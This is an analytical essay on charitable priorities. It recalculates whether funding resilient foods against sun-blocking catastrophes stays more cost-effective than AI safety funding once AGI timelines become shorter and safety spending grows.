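The same thing happens when a donor can't decide between two forecasts. Suppose she gives equal weight to two constant-rate forecasts, one with a median of 5 years and the other 25. Her overall median is about 10 years. A single constant rate with that median would give an average wait of 14.6 years, but her average is 21.6 because the slower forecast leaves a good chance of a very long wait. For food preparation, which helps in every year before it becomes obsolete, the average matters more than the median. For a safety project that needs three years, the relevant figure is the chance that AGI arrives within those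 three years.

### People working on AI safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that AI safety has the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy. The 2022 estimates were 300 and 100, so total staffing grew by about 40% a year and technical staffing by 26%.

These numbers are rough. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* relies on guesses about what fraction of each organisation's staff worked on safety, and its author says in the comments that some may be too high. A commenter thought the total was probably a significant underestimate.

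Counting non-technical staff, the AI safety field has already passed 1,000 people, the simulation's 95th percentile for the number of researchers. The number of technical researchers alone has passed the simulation's mean of about 500. At 26% annual growth, it would reach about 1,000 at the end of 2027 and 3,000 by September 2032.

But the 2022 paper counts whole careers, and many of today's researchers joined recently. Five hundred careers of 30 years would be 15,000 person-years. If the field grew steadily between 2022 and 2025, it did only about 2,100 person-years of work in that time. The total would reach 15,000 in about 2037 if the field stayed at 1,100 people. If the field kept growing at 40% a year, the total would be about 6,000 at the end of 2027 and reach 15,000 in 2030. So the field can already have more people than in the model and still do much less work before an early AGI.

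### Philanthropic money

The Longterm Wiki puts AI safety funding at $110 million to $130 million in 2024. Funders' plans for 2026 are much larger. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that the total on the website of Longview, which directs donors' money to grants, rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. Doubling this roughly six-month increase gives about $354 million for the year. Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20 million to $40 million.

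Together these come to about $480 million, but this isn't a reliable total for AI safety. Longview may direct less in the second half of the year, some of the money may go to other causes, and two funders may count the same grant. But the sum leaves out Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which gave about $1 billion to all causes in 2025. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* could count only its public AI safety grants. Another large funder plans to give $1 billion across all causes in 2026.

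EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* gives a less careful estimate, putting safety funding at 0.0004% of world GDP, or very roughly $450 million a year. It also says that safety gets at most a ten-thousandth as much as work on making AI more capable. Together, these figures imply that capabilities spending is at least $4.5 trillion a year, which is far too high, so one or both figures are probably wrong or measure something else.

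The simulation estimated the value of an extra dollar of safety spending, assuming a lifetime total of $3 billion. If philanthropists spend a constant $500 million a year from the start of 2026, they would add $1 billion by the end of 2027, about $3.4 billion by September 2032 and $12.5 billion by the end of 2050. The $3 billion is therefore a reasonable estimate of philanthropic spending if AGI arrives in the early 2030s, but too high if it arrives in 2027 and much too low if it arrives in 2050.

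Funding may also keep growing. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that philanthropists could soon have about $370 billion in assets and spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year on all causes. If 1% of that spending went to AI safety, the field would receive $370 million to $1 billion a year. Chuzeville built his model because that share is so uncertain. It depends on when donors can sell their assets, how quickly they donate the money and which causes they choose.

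### Governments and AI companies

These totals cover philanthropy. Government safety institutes and AI companies also pay for research that could prevent a catastrophe. Their work belongs in *x* too, because under logarithmic returns it doesn't matter who paid for useful work or why.

It is hard to decide how much company work is useful in this sense. Training a chatbot not to insult customers may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover, while research on detecting deception by a model could help a lot, even if the company does it to sell a better product. Company researchers can also study the newest models, which most outsiders can't. But a company may keep its results secret, in which case they would help only that company. McCandlish said Anthropic had redacted METR's report partly because the information was commercially sensitive and partly to avoid showing other companies how to go faster.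 Companies might withhold safety findings for similar reasons.

Suppose donors spend $3 billion before AGI and companies spend $10 billion on work they call safety. If a tenth of the company work is relevant, *x* is $4 billion, and the next dollar is worth 25% less than it would be without that work. If half is relevant, *x* is $8 billion and the next dollar is worth 62% less. The $10 billion is only an example, but an AI company with a $50 billion annual budget would spend $500 million a year on safety if it devoted 1% to it, about as much as the 2026 philanthropic plans combined. Uncertainty about company work can therefore matter as much as uncertainty about donations.

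### Money for resilient foods

Resilient foods have received far less. The direct spending already mentioned, including the Penn State grant, comes to about $4 million. The safety donations planned for 2026 alone are about 120 times that. The $4 million is only a minimum for *x*, because it leaves out other spending since 2022, including ALLFED's own budget.

The missing spending makes a big difference because *x* is so small. If ALLFED and others have spent another $10 million since 2022, the next dollar is worth less than a third of what it would be if the total were still $4 million. For AI safety, an extra $10 million would hardly change a total in the billions.

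Money for AI is also hard to separate from money for other catastrophic risks. The bulletin's count of Coefficient Giving's grants combines a fund for AI with the GCR Opportunities Fund, which covers global catastrophic risks more broadly. A grant for preparing food for catastrophes could therefore be counted as AI safety spending, though the food field is currently so small that the grant would barely affect the total.

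## Whether advanced AI would end the usefulness of food preparation

Denkenberger and colleagues assume that food preparations will stop mattering once AGI arrives, whether it goes well or badly. But their simulation doesn't include an arrival date for AGI, and they based its periods of usefulness on other reasoning. A donor who expects AGI sooner has to decide how much to trust the assumption before shortening those periods.

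It is one case of a broader claim, that advanced AI will make most other charitable work pointless. People who believe this give three main reasons:

- Aligned AI, meaning AI that does what people intend, will solve the other problems anyway.
- Misaligned AI will kill everyone, so the other problems won't matter.
- AI will change the world so much that today's plans won't fit it, so donors should save their money until things settle down.

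### If aligned AI solves the problem

The usual reply is that once a solution exists, people still have to design the equipment, find the energy to run it, make it work with older systems and gain legal and social acceptance for it. HIV drugs work very well, for instance, but patients still die when governments cut the programmes that deliver them.

A similar disagreement about factory farming shows how uncertain the timing is. Some people guess that once AI has designed a cheap way to make meat substitutes, investors could build enough factories in parallel within a couple of years. Others accept this but expect laws and customers' tastes to hinder adoption. In a famine, few people would refuse protein from bacteria. But food stocks last only around six months, so a two-year building programme would have to start well before the catastrophe.

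Food preparation could stay useful for some years after AGI arrives, even if all goes well. If a volcano blocked the sun a year after AGI arrived, the world might have excellent designs for protein factories but very few factories. After a decade, companies might already have built large ones for commercial reasons, which would leave the world partly prepared.

However, slow construction is a weaker argument for food preparation than it seems, because the $100 million programme wouldn't pay for the factories, and AI could probably do much of the programme's planning and research quickly. Famine would still be dangerous because factories take time to build, but that doesn't make a plan written in 2026 any better than one an AI could write in 2032.

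Denkenberger and colleagues also mention measuring the benefit by how much sooner large-scale food production would start after a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that an unprepared world needs six months to plan and twelve to build, so planning in advance saves six months. If AI could do the planning in one month, advance planning would save only one month, but the world would still go without enough food for the year it takes to build.

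The table gives a rough judgement of which parts of food preparation AI could supply quickly.

| Part | What AI could do quickly | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes and process designs | Most of the design work | Tests in real equipment |
| Plans for converting factories | A detailed draft for each site | Inspections, spare parts and staff training |
| New factories | Better designs and schedules | Construction, machinery and power supply |
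| Government plans | Drafts and simulated emergencies | Legal powers, budgets and drills |
| Trade agreements | Proposed terms | Negotiation, and trust that exporters will keep selling |

Donors who expect AGI soon should therefore favour the options in the right-hand column where they can afford them, such as a trial in a working paper mill or an emergency plan that a government adopts. Trade agreements would help but may not be essential. Denkenberger and colleagues think national leaders could still significantly improve civilisation's chances without trade if they knew about the foods and produced them at home.

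Reaching those leaders during a crisis is also one of the cheap first steps that make the next dollar spent on food preparation look so valuable. An AI assistant could do much of this work if leaders asked it and believed its answer, so some of the cheapest opportunities in food preparation may be among the first to lose their value.

The AI also has to be working when people need it. A nuclear war between the United States and Russia could destroy data centres, or cut them off from power and communications. Printed plans and trained staff would still be there. A distant eruption would leave most computers running, so plans made in advance have a bigger advantage over AI in a nuclear war than after an eruption.

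Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* (2023) questions whether aligned AI could remove all other existential risks. AI might predict a supervolcanic eruption or soften its effects but be unable to stop it, and preventing wars between great powers could be even harder. Developers might also have to make AI less capable to keep it safe. These are good reasons to expect some catastrophes after AGI. But Denkenberger and colleagues assume only that AGI would provide technology to withstand failed harvests, and withstanding them is much easier than preventing every eruption and war.

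### If AI makes present plans obsolete

Delaying food preparation until after AGI is risky because the sun-blocking catastrophe could happen first. Also, if funding stops for ten years, the engineers and planners will find other jobs, and there may be nobody left who can adapt the work to the new conditions.

Some of the work would also stay useful after advanced AI arrives. AI won't change how many calories people need, and what researchers learn about growing seaweed in dim light will probably stay true. Government plans are more likely to become outdated, since AI could change which ministries matter, who runs the factories or even which governments exist.

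In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that by the end of the century, unless something unforeseeable happened, human life would have ended, civilisation would have fallen back into barbarism, or a single government would rule the world. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy still mattered after nuclear weapons were invented. One failed prediction is weak evidence about AI, but it is a reason to assign some probability to a future in which today's plans still work.

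The argument for waiting also counts against AI safety work. Today's safety research may not apply to the systems that eventually become dangerous, and new laws or companies could make current policy work irrelevant. A donor who rejects food preparation because it may become obsolete should ask whether each safety project may become obsolete too.

Advanced AI is mostly not a concern for short-lived projects. Mosquito nets last about three years, so a donor buying them hardly needs to consider what AI will do in ten years. Food preparation is more vulnerable because it only does good if a catastrophe happens while the plans are still useful. A $50,000 guide for officials might be worth having even if it were useful for only three years, but a $20 million pilot plant would be harder to justify for that period.

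### The chance of a later AI catastrophe

If misaligned AI kills everyone in 2035, preventing a collapse in 2030 gains humanity only five years. This risk makes food preparation less valuable, but not worthless unless an AI catastrophe is certain.

How much less depends on the chance of surviving AI. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, analyse how to divide a budget between several independent risks when humanity has to survive all of them. Let *n* be the chance that a sun-blocking catastrophe ruins humanity's future, and *r* the chance that AI does so later. Then

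chance of surviving both = (1 − *n*) × (1 − *r*)

Lowering *n* by a small amount *d* raises this chance by *d* × (1 − *r*), while lowering *r* by the same amount raises it by *d* × (1 − *n*).

Suppose food preparation lowers the famine risk *n* from 3% to 2%. If the AI risk *r* is 10%, the chance of surviving both rises from 87.3% to 88.2%, a gain of 0.9 percentage points. If *r* is 50%, it rises from 48.5% to 49%, a gain of 0.5 points. Lowering *r* from 50% to 49% while *n* stays at 3% gains 0.97 points, almost twice as much as the one-point reduction in famine risk.

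The effect is small when both risks are low. In a forum discussion of the study, Elga compared a risk that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving with one that it has a 99% chance of surviving. Raising the 90% chance slightly does 10% more good than raising the 99% chance by the same amount. If the lower chance is 80% instead, the advantage is about 24%.

People tend to overlook this. Elga and colleagues asked 783 participants to divide an imaginary $100 million between three disasters. The participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. The researchers suggest showing decision-makers whole budgets, each with its effect on total risk, instead of a separate price for reducing each risk.

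Dollars per one-in-a-million reduction is a separate measure, which can be corrected for food preparation by dividing the cost by 1 − *r*. Sandberg's inputs gave about $7,500 for food preparation, which becomes $8,300 if *r* is 10% and $15,000 if *r* is 50%. This correction alone rarely reverses the ranking. The reported ratio of 4 for the last dollar in the E model falls below 1 only if *r* is above 75%, and the average ratio of 20 in the S model only if *r* is above 95%.

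A higher *r* has a larger effect on the AI side. The simulation assumes that doubling all safety work would avert 3% of the bad scenarios, so the work does more good if those scenarios are more likely. Raising the simulation's estimate of AI risk from about 5.5% to 50% makes safety research nine times as valuable if the 3% stays fixed. The table applies both changes to the reported average ratios of 20 and 10.

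| Chance of an AI catastrophe | S model, food side only | S model, both sides | E model, food side only | E model, both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 9.9 | 9 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 10 | 1.1 | 5 | 0.55 |

At 50%, the two causes are about level in the S model and AI safety is ahead in the E model. The higher ratios calculated from the paper's percentiles would still favour food, at about 12 and 5.5. Keeping the 3% fixed may also overstate the effect of safety work, because someone who thinks catastrophe is that likely probably also thinks the problem is hard, and might expect doubling the work to avert less than 3% of the bad scenarios.

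### Risks that remain after AGI

Humanity faces other threats besides AI and famine. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that people overstate the value of reducing one risk when they ignore the "background risk" from all the others. A civilisation that survives this century can expect an average of about four more if the chance of extinction is 20% in every century, and about 1,000 more if the chance is 0.1%.

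Background risk after AGI affects the value of food preparation and AI safety equally, because humanity has to survive it whichever one was funded. It doesn't change which is more cost-effective, but it matters to a donor comparing either with mosquito nets.

The longer future that aligned AI could bring weakens the claim that it makes food preparation pointless. If aligned AI would reduce the risk per century from 20% to 0.1%, the expected future after it would be about 250 times as long, so reaching it with civilisation intact would be far more valuable. Each year of food preparation before AGI would then protect much more, although there would be fewer such years. Safety work would also become more valuable, because it raises the chance that the AI is aligned.

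That long, safe future is not guaranteed. Rethink Priorities lists 18 premises that the strongest version of this view may need, including that aligned AI stays aligned and that no bad actor ever controls it. If each premise had an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all 18 are true would be 0.00038%. Rethink Priorities offers this number only as an illustration, since some premises may be unnecessary and many are correlated.

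### Undercut or outweighed

Showing that food preparation would keep all its value despite advanced AI isn't enough to justify funding it, because AI safety could still be worth more. Some people think this is the real reason to favour AI safety, and that arguments about whether AI makes other causes useless are irrelevant.

They are right that donors need to compare the causes directly, as Denkenberger and colleagues tried to do. In such a comparison, advanced AI that made food preparation less useful would only lower the estimated value of food preparation. If AI removes 90% of that value, the reported average ratios of food preparation's cost-effectiveness to AI safety's fall to 2 and 1. Even a large loss of value need not reverse the ranking, but it can easily erase food preparation's advantage if the original estimates were too favourable.

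The importance of AI doesn't settle the question either. A particular safety project may achieve nothing, or may speed up the development of dangerous AI. AI can also make some other causes more valuable. For example, if lack of knowledge is now the main obstacle to making biological weapons, and AI removes that obstacle, controls on the ingredients become much more important.

### AI could make a catastrophe more likely

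Food preparation would also gain value if AI raised the yearly chance of a disaster that destroys harvests. Rethink Priorities suggests that AI could speed up arms races and the development of risky technologies such as bioengineering. AI could also cause false alarms if militaries used it in their warning systems. This matters because the S model counts only nuclear wars that start by mistake. But a reliable AI might catch false alarms that people would miss.

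AI could also change which country is strongest. Denkenberger and colleagues cite a count in which 12 of 16 changes in the world's leading military power involved a war, though they warn against taking this literally for the present day. The count is weak evidence about AI because 16 cases are few and nuclear weapons have since made war between great powers far more destructive for both sides. Still, a government that expected a rival to gain a decisive lead through AI might take more risks to prevent it.

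None of this gives a reliable estimate of how much AI changes the risk. No full-scale nuclear war has happened, so the historical record can't show whether the yearly chance has risen from 0.6% to 1%. Laboratory studies could show whether AI helps people make dangerous germs, but estimating the yearly chance of a pandemic from the results would still require guessing how many people would try and how often they would succeed.

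If the useful period halves, the yearly chance of catastrophe has to double for food preparation to keep its value. The danger might also be concentrated in the years just before AGI. A 3% yearly chance of nuclear war gives a total chance of about 14% over five years, while a 0.6% yearly chance gives about 11% over twenty years. Food preparation would then be slightly more valuable with five useful years than with twenty, if donors could complete it before the dangerous period began.

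AI might also increase the chance of smaller harvest losses. Denkenberger and colleagues include new crop diseases, pests and weeds among the possible causes of a 10% loss, and AI could help someone engineer them. If such losses became twice as likely, the yearly benefit of food preparation would rise by about 60% in the S model but only about 1% in the E model. Doubling the chance of nuclear war would raise the benefit by about 40% in the S model and almost double it in the E model.

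An engineered human pandemic wouldn't block the sun or kill crops. Food could still run short if too many farm workers and drivers were ill or stayed at home, but the factories that make resilient foods need workers too. A higher risk of pandemics therefore strengthens the case for protective equipment and disease monitoring much more than the case for turning wood into sugar.

### A collapse before AGI

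The product (1 − *n*) × (1 − *r*) treats the two risks as independent, as the simulation does. But a famine could change how dangerous AGI is when it eventually arrives. Survivors might be less willing to cooperate, and safety researchers might have lost their funding and colleagues. The delay might also give humanity more time to learn how to build AGI safely.

Suppose that a famine would cost humanity 7% of its potential apart from any effect on AI, using Sandberg's mean for nuclear war. If the risk from AI is *r* without the famine and *r*₂ after it, the famine costs

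(1 − *r*) − 0.93 × (1 − *r*₂)

If AI risk is 10% with or without the famine, the loss from the famine is 6.3% of humanity's potential. If the famine raises AI risk to 20%, the loss is 15.6%, about two and a half times as much. Sandberg's 7% may already include some of this increase, if it allows for a later AGI locking in worse values.

A famine could also lower AI risk. In this formula, a fall from 50% to about 46% would cancel the famine's long-term harm, as would a fall from 10% to about 3%. The formula counts only the long-term future, not the billions of people who could starve, so it gives no reason to welcome a famine. But it shows that someone pessimistic about AI could think food preparation has little long-term value.

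However, food preparation doesn't prevent nuclear war. If the war destroys the factories that make AI chips, it delays AGI whether or not the survivors have enough to eat. Preparation mainly affects what happens to the survivors afterwards, including whether their governments survive and whether countries still trade with each other. That makes it more likely that preparation lowers the risk from a later AGI, though hungry survivors might also take longer to rebuild the chip industry, which would delay AGI further.

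### AI disasters with survivors

AI could also do enormous harm without killing everyone. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Rethink Priorities cites, both superforecasters and experts thought an AI catastrophe was 10 to 100 times as likely as human extinction from AI. Most such catastrophes would leave survivors who would need food.

Whether resilient foods would help depends on which systems had failed. If an AI-designed crop disease ruined harvests but left industry intact, factories could turn wood into sugar and gas into protein, much as they would in a nuclear winter. If an AI system shut down power grids, those factories would stop, and preparations for a loss of electricity, such as backup radios, would be more useful.

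## The comparison recalculated for earlier AI arrival

The 2022 simulation by Denkenberger and colleagues has no input for the date AGI arrives. The date affects the result only through other inputs, so a donor who now expects AGI in five years has to change those one at a time. The calculations here don't rerun the simulation; they multiply its published ratios by simple first-order correction factors. The difference between a ratio of 1 and a ratio of 2 therefore means very little, but a ratio of 0.1 or 20 is worth taking seriously.

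### Where the date enters

Five inputs would change if AGI came sooner:

- how long food preparations stay useful, which averages 20 years in the S model and 75 in the E model
- the 100-year window over which the simulation counts existential risk
- the number of safety researchers by the time risky AGI exists, about 500 on average
- the length and cost of a research career, which the simulation prices at $6 million
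- the number of people who eventually join the field for each newcomer, 2.3 including the newcomer

The useful period matters most on the food side. Neither average came from a forecast of AGI.

The arrival date barely affects the AI side of the comparison, because a catastrophe in 2030 and one in 2110 count equally in the 100-year window. An earlier date can raise the probability that AGI arrives within the window, but not by much. If the simulation's 5.5% risk from AGI already allows for a one in five chance that AGI doesn't arrive by then, making arrival certain raises the risk to 5.5%/0.8, or 6.9%. To put the risk at 20%, a donor also has to believe that AGI is about three times as dangerous when it arrives, perhaps because it arrives early.

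The career inputs are easy to count twice. If a 30-year career costs $6 million, a year of research costs $200,000. With AGI five years away, the same 500 researchers would cost $500 million before it arrives, not $3 billion. Safety work would look six times as cost-effective, but only because total spending before AGI had fallen by the same factor. Actual spending has already passed $500 million, so this gain isn't available. A safer approach is to ignore careers and estimate total spending on safety by the time AGI arrives.

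Earlier AGI arrival changes the last input in food's favour. If AGI arrives before a newcomer has attracted anyone else, the multiplier of 2.3 falls to 1 and safety research loses 57% of its value. If a quarter of the later recruits join in time, the loss is about 42%. The tables below leave this out, so they somewhat overstate the value of safety work when AGI is near.

### How many useful years remain

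Let *h* be the yearly chance that AGI arrives, assumed constant. Let *d* be the number of years it takes to finish the food preparations, and *T* the number of years from today until they would go out of date even without AGI. In year *t*, the preparations help only if AGI hasn't arrived, which has probability e^(−*ht*). Adding up these probabilities from *d* to *T* gives

expected useful years = ∫ e^(−*ht*) d*t* = (e^(−*hd*) − e^(−*hT*)) / *h*

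With a median arrival five years away, *h* is 0.693/5, or 0.139. If the preparations were ready today and would otherwise last 20 years, the formula gives (1 − 0.0625)/0.139, or 6.8 years. The table gives the results for other medians.

| Median time until AGI | S model, ready now | S model, ready in 3 years | E model, ready now | E model, ready in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.9 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
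| 5 years | 6.8 | 4.3 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| 10 years | 11 | 8.1 | 14 | 12 |
| 25 years | 15 | 12 | 32 | 29 |
| No AGI | 20 | 17 | 75 | 72 |

With a five-year median, even preparations that never went out of date would have only 1/*h*, or 7.2, useful years. The S and E models therefore give nearly the same number of useful years, although the S model started with 20 and the E model with 75. If the S model's 20 years already allowed for some chance of AGI, that chance has been counted twice, but correcting this would raise the model's useful years from 6.8 to at most 7.2.

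The shape of the forecast also affects the number of useful years. Giving equal weight to forecasts with medians of 5 and 25 years produces an overall median of about 10 years, and leaves 11 useful years in the S model and 19 in the E model. A constant yearly chance of AI arrival with the same overall median also leaves 11 years in the S model, but only 14 in the E model.

The formula uses the average *T*, whereas the simulation draws *T* from a range. Using the S model's full range of 5 to 50 years reduces the 6.8 to about 6, because some preparations would go out of date before AGI arrived.

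### The ratios with fewer useful years

If nothing else changes, the benefit of food preparation falls in proportion to its useful years. The table applies this reduction to the published ratios of food preparation's cost-effectiveness to AI safety's, assuming the preparations are ready immediately.

| Money for resilient foods | S: published | S: 25-year median | S: 5-year median | E: published | E: 25-year median | E: 5-year median |
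|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next dollar in 2022 | 400 | 310 | 135 | 100 | 42 | 10 |
| Average over the programme | 20 | 15 | 6.8 | 10 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 millionth dollar | 6 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 4 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

Earlier AI arrival reduces the ratio much more in the E model because so much of that model's benefit came from the later decades. For the last dollar, food becomes less cost-effective than AI safety once the median arrival date is less than about 13 years away in the E model, or a little over two years away in the S model. If the programme takes three years to prepare, a five-year median reduces the last dollar's ratio to 1.3 in the S model and 0.25 in the E model.

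The first row is also out of date because it assumes past spending of about $1 million on resilient foods, and the known total is now at least $4 million. That divides the ratios for the next dollar by four, to about 34 and 2.4 with a five-year median. If the total is $14 million, they are about 10 and 0.7. Cheap steps that officials could use within months lose little value from the time needed to prepare them, so they remain more worthwhile than the rest of the programme.

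Denkenberger and colleagues' reversal test never used useful periods this short; its shortest in the E model was 30 years, more than four times what a five-year median gives. With the ratio for the next dollar reduced to 10, their pessimistic value for the yearly chance of nuclear war, 0.018%, is enough by itself to put AI safety ahead, whereas the original test needed five changes. In the S model, which originally needed three changes, their low values for the chance of nuclear war and the damage from a 10% harvest loss are now enough.

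The share of runs in which food is more cost-effective than AI safety falls less than the ratios do. If both cost-effectiveness estimates are roughly log-normal, a five-year median for AI arrival lowers the confidence that the last dollar spent on food is more cost-effective from 84% to about 73% in the S model, and from 93% to about 65% in the E model. Food would still be more cost-effective in most of the E model's runs, even though its mean ratio there is only 0.4. The electricity study had the same pattern.

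The published mean for AI safety also looks too high. The published percentiles imply that food is ahead for the last dollar by 46 to 1 in the S model and 26 to 1 in the E model. A five-year median for AI arrival reduces those ratios to 16 to 1 and 2.5 to 1. So if the published means contain an error, the loss of useful years doesn't by itself reverse the ranking.

Two smaller corrections also favor food preparation. First, the simulation's yearly chance of nuclear war is an average over a long period in which the chance gradually falls. With early AGI, only the first years count, and in the E model the chance in those years is about 0.7%, against an average of 0.5%. With a five-year median, this correction makes food preparation about 40% more valuable in the E model, but less than 10% more valuable in the S model, where harvest losses provide most of the benefit. Second, food preparation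 may stay useful for a while after AGI, because the world would still have to build factories. Two extra years would raise the 6.8 and 7.2 useful years to 8.6 and 9.2.

### The AI side

The cost-effectiveness of safety work rises in proportion to the risk from AI. Under logarithmic returns, it falls in proportion to the total that people spend before AGI arrives. This gives

new ratio = published ratio × (useful years / original useful years) × (safety total / $3 billion) × (5.5% / AI risk)

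The table applies the formula with a five-year median and food preparations that are ready now. It leaves the effect of doubling all safety work at 3% of the bad scenarios.

| AI risk | Safety total before AGI | S: average | S: last dollar | E: average | E: last dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | $3 billion | 6.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 5.5% | $10 billion | 23 | 6.8 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 5.5% | $30 billion | 68 | 20 | 9.6 | 3.8 |
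| 20% | $3 billion | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 20% | $10 billion | 6.2 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 20% | $30 billion | 19 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

With the same arrival date, the S model's ratio for the last dollar ranges from 0.6 to 20, and the E model's from 0.1 to 3.8. A donor therefore can't determine the ranking from an AI timeline alone. In the rows with a 20% risk, the cost-effectiveness of food should fall by about another 15%, because the people it saves would be less likely to survive AGI afterwards.

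The estimate that doubling all safety work would avert 3% of the bad scenarios may be the least reliable number in the formula. Earlier AGI could raise or lower it, because today's safety work would be more relevant but have less time to produce results. If the figure is 6% instead, every ratio in the table halves.

Safety projects also take time, so a fair comparison includes a delay for them as well as for the food programme. With a five-year median, there is a 34% chance that AGI arrives within three years. If a safety project needs three years, it loses that share of its value, and a food programme that needs as long loses about the same. The ratios therefore hardly change when both take equally long.

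### Which safety total to use

The simulation's $3 billion now looks too low even if AGI comes soon. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, updated on 1 November 2026, puts AI safety grants at about $570 million for 2025 and a projected total of about $1.85 billion for 2026. The $480 million in plans counted earlier did not include Coefficient Giving, which accounts for $1 billion of the 2026 total. Other large entries include $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and $200 million from Longview.

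The true figure for 2026 is probably lower than $1.85 billion. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and according to the bulletin, some money may be counted twice when one funder gives to another. As of 1 November, the OpenAI Foundation hadn't published a list of the AI grants it said in June it was finalising. Even so, with about $120 million for 2024, the total for 2024 to 2026 is roughly $2.5 billion. The cumulative total will probably pass $3 billion during 2027.

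An earlier AGI would stop this total growing sooner. Suppose donors have spent $2.5 billion by the end of 2026 and add $1.85 billion a year after that. With a five-year median, the average total when AGI arrives is about $16 billion. But the value of the next dollar depends on the average of one over the total, as Cotton-Barratt pointed out, so the early arrivals with low totals count for more. The calculation is

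∫ *h* e^(−*ht*) / (2.5 + 1.85*t*) d*t* ≈ 1/8.7

with the integral running from today onwards. The next safety dollar is therefore worth as much as if the total were certain to be $8.7 billion. With a 25-year median, the equivalent total is $23 billion. Moving the median from 25 years to 5 makes the next safety dollar about 2.7 times as valuable, provided that donors keep spending at the same rate.

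### Does everything cancel out?

Denkenberger thinks that the changes since 2021 roughly cancel, so the case for spending hundreds of millions of dollars on resilience, compared with AI safety, hasn't changed much. In the 2026 discussion of *Introducing Impact List*, he accepted that AI timelines had become much shorter and that this could leave fewer years in which nuclear and pandemic risks matter. But he expected far more than $3 billion of safety spending, especially if the total includes the pay and stock options of safety staff at AI companies. He also argued that the war in Ukraine and AI's potential to destabilise relations between countries had raised the yearly risk of nuclear war, and that AI had raised the risk of engineered pandemics.

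He put no numbers on most of these changes, but the part about dates and spending can be tested. The table uses the donations projected above and assumes no increase in nuclear or AI risk. A result of 1 means food's advantage over safety is the same as in the published paper.

| Median time until AGI | Equivalent safety total | Change in food's advantage, S model | Change in food's advantage, E model |
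|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $5.6 billion | × 0.27 | × 0.07 |
| 5 years | $8.7 billion | × 0.98 | × 0.28 |
| 10 years | $13 billion | × 2.3 | × 0.8 |
| 25 years | $23 billion | × 6.0 | × 3.3 |

If the median date for AI's arrival is five years away, Denkenberger is almost exactly right on the S model's inputs. Food loses two thirds of its useful years, but the next dollar spent on safety also loses two thirds of its value, so the ratio for the last dollar stays at about 6. He is wrong on Sandberg's inputs, because the ratio falls from 4 to about 1.1, or to about 1.5 after allowing for the higher chance of nuclear war in the early years. Food's advantage on those inputs is as large as in 2022 only if the median is at least 11 years away.

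These results answer Denkenberger's question of whether the published comparison still holds now that both timelines and spending have changed. A donor who has just moved her own median from 25 years to 5 has a different question, because her change of mind doesn't affect how much other people give each year. For her, food's advantage falls about sixfold in the S model and twelvefold in the E model. The large increase in safety spending has kept the published ratios from falling further, but earlier arrival still weakens the case for food on both sides of the comparison.

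With Sandberg's inputs and a five-year median, the changes would cancel only if the equivalent safety total were about $31 billion. Spending by AI companies could make up some of the difference. Impact List counts work at the companies at 30% of its cost, and Denkenberger thinks the total would be well above $3 billion even with that discount.

Stock options are a doubtful measure of this work, though, because a safety researcher whose shares triple in value doesn't do three times as much research. Higher pay at AI companies makes a donor's next dollar less valuable only if the donor has to match that pay to hire someone equally good. Some donors probably have to, but one who funds a university group or a small nonprofit may not.

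Denkenberger also says that in its scenario *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project hopes for trillions of dollars of safety spending. In the scenario, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. Food preparations would also get about ten more years of use in that future, so it would be a mistake to combine the trillions in spending with a 2030 arrival.

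The possibility of such spending changes little unless its probability is high. If there is a 10% chance that the total reaches a trillion dollars and a 90% chance that it stays near $8.7 billion, the next safety dollar loses only about 10% of its expected value, because its value is unchanged in nine cases out of ten.

A higher risk of nuclear war could also make up the difference on Sandberg's inputs, but the yearly chance would have to average about 1.8%, which is above the 95th percentile of his range. A doubling to 1% is more plausible and would raise food's ratio for the last dollar from 1.1 to a little over 2. In the S model, no increase in nuclear risk is needed with a five-year median. With a two-year median, even doubling the risk would leave food with well under half of its original advantage.

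The pandemic argument gives little support to resilient foods, but Denkenberger was defending ALLFED's work and resilience more broadly, and ALLFED also works on pandemics. His conclusion could be right for all of that work but too optimistic for a resilient food project such as making sugar in a paper mill.

His list omits the risk from AI itself. If a donor thinks that risk has risen from 5.5% to 20%, the last-dollar ratios calculated with a five-year median and the projected donations fall to about 1.6 in the S model and 0.3 in the E model. A donor who expects early AGI because recent progress has been alarmingly fast may well have raised their estimate of the risk for the same reason.

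He notes that the simulation's median cost for AI safety, $2.5 million per one-in-a-million reduction in risk, agrees fairly well with Impact List's estimate of $1.2 million. But the $2.5 million applies to a dollar spent after the first $3 billion, a total he now considers too low. After $8.7 billion, the cost is about $7 million, six times Impact List's estimate. If Impact List is right about the value of safety donations today, the simulation underestimates that value by a factor of six. Correcting for this makes the last dollar spent on food about as cost-effective as AI safety in the S model and much less cost-effective in the E model. Impact List's estimate is too rough to be strong evidence against him, but he can't use it to support the old comparison while also raising the total for safety spending.

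The choice of food estimate still matters at least as much as the date. Rethink Priorities' estimate for food pilots, a much less favourable $2.6 million, includes the risk of nuclear war over the rest of the century, about 75 years. If the median time to AI arrival were five years, only about 7 of those years would count, and the cost would rise to about $27 million. That is roughly four times the $7 million for AI safety, whereas the simulation's median cost for food, using Sandberg's inputs, would rise from $6,500 to only about $68,000.
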